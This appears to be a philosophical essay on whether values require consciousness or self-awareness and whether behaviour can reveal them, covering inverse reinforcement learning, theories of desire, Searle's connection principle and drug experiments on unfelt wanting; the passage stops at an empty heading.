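# Whether Values Require Consciousness or Self-Awareness, and Whether Behaviour Reveals Them

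## The claim in four parts, and the terms it needs

A value is something that an agent cares about for its own sake and that guides its choices. Honesty, a quiet life and the welfare of one's children can all be values. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to have values, and the dispute has branches in psychology and economics. Some philosophers think that only a being with feelings can care about anything. Others see a value as little more than a stable pattern in what an agent does. On that view, an agent without feelings could have values too, and a patient observer could work out what they are. The dispute has also come up among AI researchers, some of whom want to build machines that learn what people value by watching them.

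In *Literature Review*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger surveyed what 22 authors in AI safety had written about the nature of human values up to the beginning of 2019. One of them was Gordon Worley, founder of the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute. His entry in PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, is titled *G Gordon Worley III* and describes work that applies phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the inside, to the dangers of advanced AI. Worley wrote in a short statement to Turchin and Denkenberger that values are "inextricably tied to the existence of consciousness" because they come from self-aware experience. He concluded from this that values have a simple structure, the same everywhere, with richly detailed content inside it. He added that his view "necessarily suggests" that behavioural methods cannot fully discover an agent's values, because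 some part always stays internal and hidden, perhaps even from the agent.

Those three sentences contain four claims. The consciousness thesis is that values depend on conscious, self-aware experience. The structure thesis is that all values share one simple form, however varied their content. The behaviour thesis is that watching what an agent does never fully reveals its values. The opacity thesis is that part of an agent's values may be hidden from the agent too.

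Worley presents the other three theses as consequences of the consciousness thesis. He was writing a private message and left out the steps in between, which need extra premises. To get from consciousness to a universal structure, one has to add that conscious experience has the same simple form in every being that has it. Without that premise, someone could agree that only conscious beings have values and still expect a bat's values and a monk's to have no structure in common. To reach the behaviour thesis, one has to add that some differences in experience make no difference to what the agent would do in any situation. Otherwise, a thorough enough observer could infer values from behaviour even though they came from experience.

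The opacity thesis is a little at odds with the claim that is supposed to support it. If my values arise from my self-aware experience, one would expect me to know them better than anyone else does. Worley hedges here with a "may", and the two claims can be reconciled, since a person can be fully aware of a feeling and know nothing of what produced it. Still, the four claims can be true or false separately, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest.

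### Conscious and self-aware

The consciousness thesis contains two conditions. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, introduces the first with examples such as the sting of a pinch on the back of the hand, a tune hummed silently, and the feeling of thirst. There is something it is like to be in each of these states, and philosophers call this property phenomenal consciousness. Schwitzgebel treats "phenomenal" as optional because this is the primary sense of "consciousness". The early visual processing that works out an object's shape from the light on the retina lacks this property, as does a person's knowledge that pomegranates are red when she isn't thinking about it.

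A state is access conscious, by contrast, when its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Someone who reads "no milk" on the fridge door can mention it, plan around it and stop at the shop. Access consciousness depends on how information can be used, so a computer program in which one part passes its results to the others has something like it in a trivial sense.

Self-awareness is an agent's representation of itself and its own states, as when a man notices that he is snapping at his colleagues because he skipped lunch. Self-awareness and feeling each seem possible without the other. A phone that displays its battery level represents one of its own states, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. A newborn may well feel hunger without any notion that it is the one who is hungry.

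Some philosophers would dispute the second example because they hold that every experience includes at least a minimal awareness of itself, or a sense of oneself as the one having it. Schwitzgebel includes both ideas in a list of ten "possibly essential" features of consciousness, and argues that we cannot tell by introspection or by analysing concepts which of the ten are essential. He does not expect science to settle the question soon either. Consciousness may therefore require self-awareness, but we are not justified in assuming that it does.

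Worley's statement uses "consciousness" and "self-aware experience" as though they were one condition, because elsewhere he counts a thing as phenomenally conscious when it has a feedback loop nested inside another, so that it registers its own registering. By this definition, a steam engine with one governor, the device that regulates its speed, is not conscious, but an engine with a second governor regulating the first is. This defines a simple kind of self-monitoring. It leaves open whether such an engine feels anything, which is the question the examples of the pinch and the thirst were meant to raise.

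The consciousness thesis could therefore mean that values require feeling, that they require self-representation, or that they require both. A newborn that feels hunger but has no idea of itself could have values on the first reading, but not on the other two.

### Why AI researchers asked

According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the usual plan for making a very capable AI safe is alignment, in which the machine learns human values and then acts on them. The plan needs a way to represent goals inside the machine, a procedure for learning values, and some idea of what "human values" are. Choosing any one of these constrains the others.

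The learning procedure is often a mathematical one, and its vocabulary is easiest to see in a small case. Take Nora, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as its example of a person who desires tea. A reward function gives a number to each state that an agent can be in, or to each move from one state to another, and researchers use it to model what the agent is after. For Nora it might give 1 to having a cup of tea and 0 to not having one. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, and it is the formal stand-in for behaviour: at four o'clock, put the kettle on. Between them comes the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, well or badly. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

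p(R) = π.

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, runs this backwards. The observer sees π, the trips to the kettle, and tries to infer R, the tea.

A flatmate who watched Nora for years might still not know whether she wants the tea or ten minutes away from her screen, because either reward would send her to the kitchen at four. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether any amount of data would determine a single answer. The problem is harder if the planner is also unknown, since Nora might want coffee and keep picking up the wrong tin. Stuart Armstrong has proved that an observer can learn nothing about the reward function from behaviour alone, without further assumptions. His argument does not depend on whether the agent is conscious, so something like the behaviour thesis could be true even if the consciousness thesis is false.

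Any such method assumes that the person has values and that their behaviour shows enough of them. Armstrong doubts that researchers are justified in making even the first assumption. He remarks that it is hard to make a procedure converge "onto something you haven't defined". According to Can Eren Sezener, whom Turchin and Denkenberger also cover, most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the agent can fully observe its environment, that the environment behaves in the same way throughout, that the agent acts optimally or nearly so, and that its reward function never changes. He finds these assumptions reasonable for a task such as grasping an object but unrealistic for high-level human values. On Worley's view, even a method that made none of these assumptions would miss part of its target.

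### What the researchers take values to be

Turchin and Denkenberger sort the theories they found along two axes. The first is how complex the theory takes values to be, not how complex the theory itself is. Values might be as simple as a single desire for pleasure, or two drives for survival and reproduction, or as complex as a matrix of associations between concepts and rewards. The second axis runs from internalist theories, which hold that values exist inside the brain whether or not anyone finds a way to learn them, to behaviourist theories, which hold that values appear only in behaviour such as choice or approval. Behaviourist theories tend to merge values with the method of extracting them.

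Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay are internalists with a relatively simple account. They start from seven emotional systems that mammals share (seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play) and look for their basis in subcortical areas of the brain, but they also add human cognition and several millennia of culture. Kaj Sotala is an internalist with a more complicated account. He thinks values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that the brain may store their worth partly as feeling. He also objects that the standard mathematical model of values leaves out inner experience, which puts him closer to Worley than most of the others are.

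Paul Christiano takes a behaviourist approach. He proposed that an AI should take whichever action it expects a person would rate highest after considering it at length, which replaces values with something measurable, approval. Sezener combines behaviourism with complexity by treating human values as an arbitrarily complex reward function that an observer infers from the sequence of a person's actions and observations. Turchin and Denkenberger object that some behaviour is unconscious or "parasitic", and therefore a poor guide to a person's values.

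Worley is near the internalist pole. He is hard to place on the complexity axis because he thinks values are simple in form but rich in content. Neither axis measures consciousness. An internalist can locate values in subcortical circuits, as Sarma and Hay do, and leave open whether anyone feels their activity.

The two reviewers also separate theories of human minds from theories that would apply to any mind. Worley's theory is in the second group, and so is Vanessa Kosoy's. Kosoy expects that aliens would have something like values, and she conjectures that there is a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality that would make the notion precise enough for practical use. Her view is close to the structure thesis, and she reaches it without appealing to experience. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that many of these theories are internally consistent and have some support but do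 not fit together, and that the field needs a higher-level theory to choose between them.

AI alignment research has mostly proceeded without a definition of values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and scored each against a list of questions about values. They judged that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, the idea that an agent picks whatever scores highest on a single scale.

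Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers, collected 576 that cite them, and worked down from the most cited, dropping those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the sample's heavy focus on preferences is partly to be expected. Two members of the team scored each paper. They reported overall agreement of around 85%, but agreement on the fifteen questions in their table averages closer to 70%. On whether a paper defines value at all, they agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22 (kappa corrects for agreement by luck; 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 79% figure is therefore uncertain. Agreement was better on whether values are measurable and on whether preferences stand in for them, and only a large error would overturn the general picture.

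Smart and colleagues did not include consciousness in their questions about the papers, which is understandable because few of the papers even offered a definition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this habit to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, where a utility or reward function represents what a person prefers, and argues that preferences should not be treated as basic.

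### Preferring, valuing and wanting

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, as when Nora prefers tea to coffee. Economists speak of a revealed preference when they attribute that ranking to her based on her choices, such as her taking tea on thirty afternoons when both were in the cupboard. Worley's usage varies. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, he treats values as the inputs that produce an agent's decisions, and preferences as statistical regularities in what the agent then does. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he proposes that values are the experience of adding up valence signals, and he uses "values" and "preferences" interchangeably.

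Valence is the positive or negative character of a mental state, its goodness or badness for the agent as the agent registers it. Enjoyment of a first sip of tea has positive valence, and the pain of a scalded tongue has negative valence. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers describes valence as pleasure and displeasure, and thinks the common-sense picture of decisions as based on beliefs and desires overlooks how often valence plays a part.

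Valuing something involves more than desiring it. Many philosophers say that it involves endorsing what one wants or identifying with it. Suppose Nora has slept badly for months and has resolved to give up caffeine. At four o'clock she still wants tea, but she values her sleep and wishes she didn't want the tea. Psychologists call a want like this ego-dystonic, meaning that it clashes with the person's view of who she is, and call a want she is happy to own ego-syntonic. *Valence & Normativity*, the second post in a series on valence, discusses this distinction and what people mean when they talk about their "values".

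A desire is the state of wanting something, whether or not the agent endorses the want. Desires move people to act and bring urges, pleasure when things go well and sorrow when they do not. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes a state a desire. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, distinguishes three main answers, on which the essential feature is leading to action, pleasure, or opening the agent to learning from rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the action-based answer the most widely held. On that theory, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her warm feelings about tea merely tend to accompany the desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a similar approach, which identifies desire by its role alongside belief in producing action, and not by any particular feeling. If either account is right, a being that felt nothing could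 still have desires.

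## Whether wanting something requires consciousness

Valuing something normally involves wanting it, so if only conscious beings can want things, then probably only conscious beings can have values. That would support the part of the consciousness thesis that concerns feeling. But showing that a being that felt nothing could want things would not show that it could value them, because valuing may also require the kind of endorsement that Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson described in different ways.

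The wants that matter most here are for things a person wants for their own sake. Nora wants the kettle on because she wants tea, so that want is instrumental. If she wants the tea for no further reason, philosophers call that desire basic, or intrinsic.

### What a desire might be

The simplest action-based theory holds that a desire is just a disposition to bring something about. Schroeder reports the objection that this counts a stutter as a desire, because a woman who tends to stutter is disposed to bring stuttering about. Many defenders therefore add belief to the theory. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this version, Nora desires tea because she does whatever she believes will get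 her some, and would try another cupboard if the first were empty. Michael Smith defends a similar theory, but Smithies notes in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that Smith also gives pleasure a part in it, and a larger one in his later work.

Defining a desire as a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about still leaves counterexamples. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and gets so nervous about it that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by identifying a desire with a state whose function is to produce the action, as the function of a heart is to pump. A belief about double faults does not have the function of causing them. There are also desires that nobody could act on,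 such as the desire never to have been born. Action theorists can reclassify these as mere wishes, or insist that some disposition to act is present even though sensible people never act on it. Like the simpler action-based theories, these refinements don't require the agent to feel anything.

In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder takes the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system to be the common cause of the actions, pleasures and habits of attention that go with desire. He argues that this system produces a kind of unconscious learning in which rewards shape what the organism does later. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive that learning, and pleasure is one of the effects. A creature that could neither move nor feel might therefore have desires, so long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. Schroeder admits that most people will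 find this outlandish before they look at the evidence.

The argument for this theory depends on the word "reward". A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reconstructs it roughly as follows: reinforcement learning theory reveals what reward is, a reward is something one desires, and so the theory will reveal what desire is. The reviewer replies that rewards in the ordinary sense go to someone who deserves them or has consciously worked for them, and that on the common-sense view they change behaviour by making people consciously expect more. If that is right, consciousness was part of the ordinary idea of reward and was lost when the word took on a technical meaning.

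Affective theories explain desire in terms of feeling. According to Smithies and Weiss, to have a basic desire for something is to feel positively about the prospect of it or negatively about the prospect of its absence, or at least to be disposed to feel that way. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) says that the word "desire" covers two attitudes, which he illustrates with a story by Justin Gosling. A man who has worked indoors all morning longs for a walk in the country. He then gets a note from an acquaintance who is badly depressed, and with a sinking heart he goes to sit with him instead. Because he chose freely, in one sense he wanted to visit the acquaintance more than he wanted the walk. But he could truthfully say afterwards that he hadn't wanted to go at all.

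Heathwood calls the attitude that goes with choice a behavioural desire, and allows that it may be only a functional state, one defined by what it does. Someone who is genuinely attracted to the idea of a walk, by contrast, finds the prospect appealing and looks forward to it with some pleasure. For Heathwood, this feeling is part of how the person relates to what he wants, rather than something added to a behavioural desire.

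Evaluative theories hold that to desire something is to find it good. The person may believe that it is good, or it may appear good to them, much as a face in a crowd may look like someone famous. In T. M. Scanlon's variant, the person keeps thinking of the thing in a favourable light and attending to considerations that seem to count for it. David Lewis showed that the belief version leads to inconsistencies within a standard form of decision theory. Animals are also a problem for evaluative theories, since rats, as Schroeder observes, seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good.

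### A thermostat, a chess program and a zombie

Three cases show what each theory implies about consciousness. The thermostat switches on a boiler when the room falls below 20 degrees. The chess program searches through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. The zombie, a hypothetical being from philosophy, is functionally identical to a person but has no experience. Nora's zombie twin puts the kettle on at four and grumbles if the tin is empty, but she experiences nothing. The table is based on the assumption that the thermostat and the program don't feel anything either.

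| To desire something is to... | Thermostat | Chess program | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| be disposed to bring it about | yes | yes | yes |
| be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | hardly | arguably | yes, if it has beliefs |
| use representations of it to drive reward-based learning | no | only if it learns that way | yes, if it represents |
| feel attracted to it, or be disposed to | no | no | no |
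| believe that it is good | no | doubtful | yes, if it has beliefs |
| have it appear good | no | doubtful | only if things can appear good without feeling |

The thermostat is too simple internally to satisfy Stalnaker's definition. If someone cut the wire to the boiler, the thermostat would keep closing the switch, because it has no information about what the switch does. A chess program comes closer. If its opponent blocks one route to checkmate, the program searches for another, using a model of where each move leads. It is a further question whether that model amounts to a set of beliefs. The case that the program has desires is weaker on the evaluative theories, because its scores measure how close a position is to a win, and it needn't represent winning as good.

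On the learning theory, whether a game-playing program wants to win depends on how engineers built it. A program with a hand-written scoring rule never learns, so it does not want to win. There is a better case that a program that improves by playing against itself wants to win, although one would have to show that it represents winning and does not merely receive a number from the training procedure. The two programs could play exactly the same moves even if only one of them wanted to win, and an observer could not tell from their games which one did. The behaviour thesis would then be true of them for reasons unrelated to experience.

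The affective theories are the only ones that imply a zombie has no desires whatever one thinks about belief and representation. This assumes that zombies are possible. Someone who thinks that experience consists in the right functional organisation will deny that Nora could have a twin with all her functions but none of her feelings, and can then accept an affective theory without separating desire from function. Smithies reports a broad consensus that no functional analysis of consciousness will succeed, because we can coherently imagine a being that functions as if it were in pain but feels nothing. However, what we can imagine is weak evidence about what is possible. The table shows only what each theory commits its defenders to, so choosing between the theories requires further argument.

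### Wanting and representing

The most general argument for the consciousness thesis begins with the fact that desires are about things. It has two premises:

1. A desire is always a desire for something, so it represents something.
2. A state can represent something in its own right only if it is conscious, or at least could become conscious.

According to Schroeder, Galen Strawson concludes that desire depends on consciousness. Strawson adds that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely tied to desire, which leads him to an affective theory.

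The word "tea" on a shopping list is about tea only because someone wrote it and someone will read it, whereas Nora's thought is about tea "in its own right" and needs no reader. Philosophers call the thought's aboutness original or intrinsic, and the word's aboutness derived. A defender of the argument would say that a chess program's board positions are like the word on the list, in that they are about chess only because we interpret them that way.

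The premise about consciousness comes from John Searle, who called it the connection principle. He based it on aspectual shape, his term for the way a mental state represents its object under some aspects and not others. Suppose Nora reaches for a blue tin of tea that, unknown to her, her flatmate has bought as a present for a friend. She wants it as tea and not as a present, although both descriptions fit the same tin. Kurthen and Linke (2010), in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, say Searle starts from the claim that every intrinsic intentional state has an aspectual shape, and that nobody can explain this in third-person terms such as those of neurophysiology. But Searle held that an unconscious state consists only of neurophysiology. He concluded that an unconscious desire can have an aspectual shape only because it can cause a conscious state that has one.

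Critics have attacked nearly every step of Searle's argument. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that his whole case is that he can think of nothing except potential consciousness to distinguish original aboutness from the imitation. They add that this has not impressed cognitive scientists who work with unconscious representations, which have helped to explain a good deal. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) traces the argument to an assumption that subjectivity implies consciousness, which is close to what Searle needed to prove. One could accept that Nora wants the tin from her own point of view and still ask whether a point of view has to be felt.

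Jürgen Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that being potentially conscious does not preserve a state's aspectual shape, as actually being conscious does. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) similarly argues that if the shape of an unconscious state consists only in its power to cause conscious ones, then the state, while unconscious, lacks the shape it needs to explain anything. This is a problem for Searle's appeal to potential consciousness, because we explain people's actions by desires they are not thinking about at the time.

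Kriegel finds two claims in Searle, which lead to different versions of the consciousness thesis. The stronger claim is that every state that represents something is itself potentially conscious. If it is true, nobody has a desire that could never come to mind. The weaker claim is that only a being that could have conscious states can have states that represent anything. It allows a person who can be conscious to have desires that could never come to mind, but it would still rule out desires in a thermostat.

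The weaker claim is enough for Worley, and it suits him better because his opacity thesis requires parts of a person's values to stay hidden. Experiments on people who act on motives they don't feel can be evidence against the claim about every desire, but they are hardly evidence against the weaker claim about every desirer, since all of the subjects are conscious. The weaker claim still needs its own defence, because if one of Nora's desires never becomes conscious, it is not obvious why her capacity to feel a pinch would make that desire about tea.

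Some philosophers hope to link desire to consciousness by starting from experience. Smithies describes an attempt to analyse beliefs and desires in terms of their relations to consciousness, which Kriegel named the phenomenal intentionality programme. Smithies and Weiss draw on Terence Horgan and John Tienson, among others, for the idea that experience has a kind of content fixed by what it is like. If another person's experience were exactly like yours, things would seem to her just as they seem to you, even if the objects around her were different. If this is right, experience is enough for a certain kind of content, but the argument that desire requires consciousness needs the claim that nothing unfelt could have content of its own.

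The claim that representation requires consciousness matters a lot, even for philosophers who prefer an action-based theory of desire. Stalnaker defined desire partly in terms of belief, and beliefs are representations. If the claim is true, a zombie has no beliefs and therefore, by Stalnaker's definition, no desires.

### Wanting and feeling

A second argument is about desire in particular rather than representation in general. It grew out of a case that Warren Quinn invented, in which a man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do this in order to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, who call him radioman, add that he acts intentionally and not by reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, and stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives. But he feels no attraction to turning them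 on. Quinn thought that this state gave the man no reason to turn on a radio, even if doing so had no downside, and was unsure whether to call it a desire.

Smithies and Weiss conclude that it is not a desire. They argue from two premises:

1. Every basic desire gives the person who has it a reason to act, and does so without needing support from any further reason.
2. Only feelings of attraction or aversion, and dispositions to have them, can give reasons in that way.

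Every basic desire is therefore such a feeling or disposition. In this argument, a reason is something that makes an action rational to some degree given the information the person has, though stronger reasons may outweigh it.

They support the premise about basic desires by comparing desire with perception. If I see that it is raining, I have a reason to believe that it is raining, and I don't need a prior reason to see what I see. Similarly, a basic desire gives me a reason to act, and I don't need a prior reason to have it. They also hold that our everyday concept of desire is partly about justification, so a state that moved us to act but justified nothing would not be a desire.

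One possible reply is that radioman does want the radios on, and that some basic desires give no reasons. Quinn left this open. Smithies acknowledges that Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit dispute the general idea that desires give reasons. Addiction is also a problem for the premise. A review of Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites research indicating that people can strongly want addictive substances that give them no pleasure and that they don't expect to enjoy. Most of us would call that wanting, but Smithies and Weiss would have to find some attraction in it or else call it compulsion.

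The argument for the premise about feelings works by elimination. They argue that a bare disposition to act gives no reason, because a person has a reason only if it is rational for her to believe on reflection alone that she has it. Radioman could discover his disposition only by noticing what he does, and he would find nothing in it to recommend turning on radios. An experience with no valence doesn't provide a reason by itself either. If you saw that someone was suffering and felt nothing about it, you might have a reason to help, but only because you had reason to believe that relieving suffering is worthwhile. Beliefs about what is good need support too, and if radioman irrationally came to believe that radios are better on, he would still have no reason to turn them on. Feelings are the remaining candidate. They rightly call this conclusion provisional, since the argument may have overlooked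 other candidates.

Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the way attraction feels explains why it gives us reasons to act, and looks instead to what affective experiences do. Attraction might, for instance, mark an option as worth pursuing and make that assessment available when we deliberate. If this function is what gives us the reason, an unfelt state with the same function would give us one too. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, similarly questions why theories of well-being should require phenomenal consciousness when access consciousness might play the same role.

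The Radioman case can't settle whether wanting requires consciousness, because Radioman lacks more than a feeling. By stipulation, he has only a disposition to turn on radios. He doesn't daydream about radios or feel disappointed when one is broken, and nothing in him marks them as worth turning on. Our sense that he has no reason to act might come from any of these gaps. A fairer test would be a zombie twin of someone who loves radios, with every function of attraction but no experience. Intuitions about that case are much less firm.

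Smithies and Weiss also accept a broader class of motivational states, which combine with representations to produce behaviour in conscious and unconscious creatures alike, but they deny that these are desires. This concession narrows their dispute with action theorists, who may feel that it gives them most of what they wanted. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "desire", but also about whether an unfeeling creature could ever have a reason to do anything.

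Smithies and Weiss agree with Michael Smith that a desire can last through periods when the person feels nothing. A man who wants to see his daughter graduate still wants it during dreamless sleep. Smith raised this point against an older view, on which desires are essentially feelings, and it is why Smithies and Weiss speak of dispositions to feel. They argue mainly that the desirer must be a being that can feel, though they also tie each basic desire to some feeling that it is disposed to cause.

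It is hard to say which feeling a desire disposes someone to have. Strawson suggested that someone who wants a thing is disposed to be pleased when she believes she has it. Smithies offers a counterexample. Charlotte once saw an odd sport on television in a bar and would like to watch it again, partly because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. She loses interest as soon as she believes that she will, or that she never will. She therefore wants to watch the sport but isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she is about to. Smithies concludes that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. The pleasure is greater when the desire is stronger.

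He thinks this also explains how we know what we want. To find out whether you want another glass of wine, you imagine having one and notice how you feel, whereas other people have to ask you or watch what you do. The argument is attractive, but Worley could not easily use it because it adds to the tension between his consciousness thesis and his opacity thesis.

The revised theory has some drawbacks. It makes desire depend on imagination as well as feeling, so an animal that enjoys warmth but can't imagine being warm has likes but no desires. Smithies accepts this. He also discusses Fred Feldman's case of a man who does his duty for its own sake but takes no pleasure in doing it or in the thought of it. Smithies is willing to say that this man has no desire to do his duty and acts because he believes it is right. But the man cares about duty for its own sake and it guides his choices, so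 it is one of his values. If Smithies is right about him, people can value things they don't desire, and a theory on which desire requires feeling doesn't establish that values require it too.

Both sides also rely on imagined creatures. David Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain as we do but has no motivation to prevent or end it. Smithies adds that the pain moves the madman to prolong it, and still finds it obvious that he wants it to stop, which would mean that desire goes with the feeling rather than the behaviour. Strawson's Weather Watchers are intelligent beings rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the weather and seem to want sunshine, though they have no capacity to act. Such cases are evidence against the claim that desire always involves a disposition to act. They don't show that desire requires feeling, because every creature in them feels. Showing that would take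 a creature that clearly lacked desires because it lacked feeling, and people disagree about cases like Schroeder's creature, which learns but can't move or feel.

### Reasons of one's own

A third argument comes from scientists and philosophers who study what consciousness is for. Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry set out the view in 2022 and developed it with Moncoucy, Dołȩga and other colleagues in 2025. They begin with Daniel Dennett's 2020 question of how organisms went from doing things for reasons to having reasons for doing them. A bacterium swims towards sugar for a reason, in the sense that natural selection favoured its ancestors for doing the same, but the bacterium does not itself have that reason.

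In rough outline, Moncoucy and colleagues argue that evolution imposes a cost function on every organism, a measure of how well its behaviour serves survival and reproduction. Some organisms nevertheless act for reasons of their own, and even do things that threaten their existence. They argue that experience has intrinsic value for such organisms. It lets them respond to what things are worth to them, as well as to what evolution has made harmful or beneficial. They add that this subjective value can be a goal of behaviour as well as a driver of it, as when people ride rollercoasters for how it feels.

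Some organisms plainly act against their evolutionary interests, but it is less clear that they need experience to do so. Natural selection gives animals rough guides to behaviour, which can lead them to their deaths when circumstances change. A moth may circle a lamp until it dies, but we needn't credit it with a reason of its own or any feeling about the lamp. Similarly, Radioman might wear himself out in a shop full of radios. Self-destructive behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence that an organism has subjective values. One would also have to show that the behaviour depends on how things feel to the organism, which is hard to separate from how it processes information about them.

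The observation about targets is more persuasive. If a person values the experience of music for its own sake, then what she values could not exist without consciousness. But people also value things that are not experiences, such as their grandchildren's safety after their own death, and the argument gives no special reason to think that only a conscious being could want those things.

Moncoucy and colleagues claim that experience broadens what an organism can respond to, and that the value of experience cannot always be reduced to other kinds of value. Both claims could be true even if some unconscious organisms had simpler values. They also describe subjective value as "preference-driven", which suggests that preferences are already present when experience acquires its value. If so, it is unclear whether those preferences also require experience.

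### Wanting as a source of experience

Hilla Jacobson's doctoral dissertation, *What Matters in Phenomenal Consciousness* (2003), reverses the consciousness thesis by arguing that experience depends on what the subject cares about. In Jacobson's view, theories of consciousness fail because they try to build experience out of representation alone. She argues that neutral information, however rich, does not produce experience. Information becomes experience because it matters to the subject, whose desires, interests and preferences give it significance, and the subjective point of view is an evaluative one. On this account, Nora's thirst feels like something partly because she wants to drink.

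On this account, Worley has the order of explanation backwards, since wanting helps to make experience possible. Every being that wants things may still be conscious, but because desire brings consciousness with it. If experience arises whenever a subject has attitudes of the right kind towards what it represents, then anything with such attitudes and representations will be conscious. Nora's zombie twin would then be impossible, provided that desires and representations are functional states.

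Jacobson therefore needs an account of desire that does not mention feeling, or the explanation would be circular. But if wanting to win only meant choosing moves that lead to winning, a chess program that represents the board might already meet the conditions for experience. Few people would accept that, so a defender of this view has to say which further features determine whether a program's preferences count as desires.

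A narrower version of the reversal explains pleasure by desire. Heathwood has argued that to be pleased about something is to want it while believing that one has it, although his attraction-based account of desire, given elsewhere, might suggest the opposite. Smithies responds with the case of Barbara, who wants to go on watching a game and knows that she is watching it. She is depressed without realising it and feels numb, so she is not pleased, even though she has both the desire and the belief. Smithies takes this as a reason to explain desire by pleasure instead. The case is less of a problem for Jacobson, who makes desire one ingredient of experience and does not claim that a satisfied desire always feels good.

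Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, identifies a different problem for philosophers who explain pleasure in terms of desire. Many of them are also drawn to representationalism, the view that what an experience is like consists entirely in what it represents. On that view experience is transparent, meaning that if you try to attend to your experience of honey, you find only the sweetness of the honey. But if honey tastes pleasant because you want the experience you are having, you must be directly aware of the experience itself, which transparency rules out. A representationalist could reply that you merely believe your desire is satisfied, but Kinakin finds it implausible that pleasure consists in such a belief. Jacobson denies that experience consists entirely in representation, and so does not hold both of the views that Kinakin shows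 to be incompatible.

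## Experiments on wanting without feeling

Arguments about Radioman and zombies depend on what we can imagine. Experimenters have looked instead for real people who work for something, or consume more of it, without any feeling that would explain it. If there are such people, a desire can move someone without being felt at the time. That would not show that a creature with no feelings at all could have desires.

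### Working for an unfelt drug

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, let five volunteers who had a history of injecting heroin earn morphine by pressing a lever. Each injection took 3,000 presses, and a light came on briefly after every 100. The volunteers had one chance to earn an injection each weekday, and each dose was available for a week. They did not keep pressing for a placebo. Four of the five kept pressing for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, and all five did for 7.5, 15 and 30 milligrams.

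The researchers also asked the volunteers how much they liked the drug, whether they could detect it and what they thought it was. On these measures, 3.75 milligrams was no different from placebo. The middle doses gave inconsistent results. At the highest dose, volunteers said they liked the drug and identified it as "dope". Lamb and colleagues concluded that a drug's effect on how people feel does not always match its power to keep them working for it, which is a problem for theories that explain drug use by euphoria.

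However, the study had only five volunteers, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none. If two of them felt slightly better after the lowest dose, the comparison could easily have missed it. A former heroin user might also have been working to relieve faint discomfort, and asking whether he liked the drug would be a poor way to find that out.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe a similar result with cocaine. Fischman let cocaine users choose between a button that delivered saline and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too low to detectably affect the heart and circulation. The users reported no effects and called both buttons worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Many insisted that they had sampled the two equally. Robinson and Berridge take this as a vivid case of unconscious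 motivation. The users' reports call for some caution, though, because people who are wrong about which button they pressed more may also be wrong about faint feelings.

Heishman, Schuh and Schuster (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, gave five male opioid users a choice between working for morphine and working for money. As the dose of morphine rose, the men worked more for it and less for the money. When the researchers doubled the payment from $1 to $2, the men worked less for the smallest dose that had kept them pressing, but no less for the largest. The men adjusted their work to what else was on offer, which makes the lever pressing in these studies look more like the product of a want than of a habit. This supports the case for unfelt wanting only if the men couldn't feel the smallest dose.

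Ratings of a drug and actual drug-taking often disagree. According to *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder*, a 2026 review, the ratings are generally more sensitive. Lamb and colleagues found the reverse, so the general disagreement does little to support their result.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

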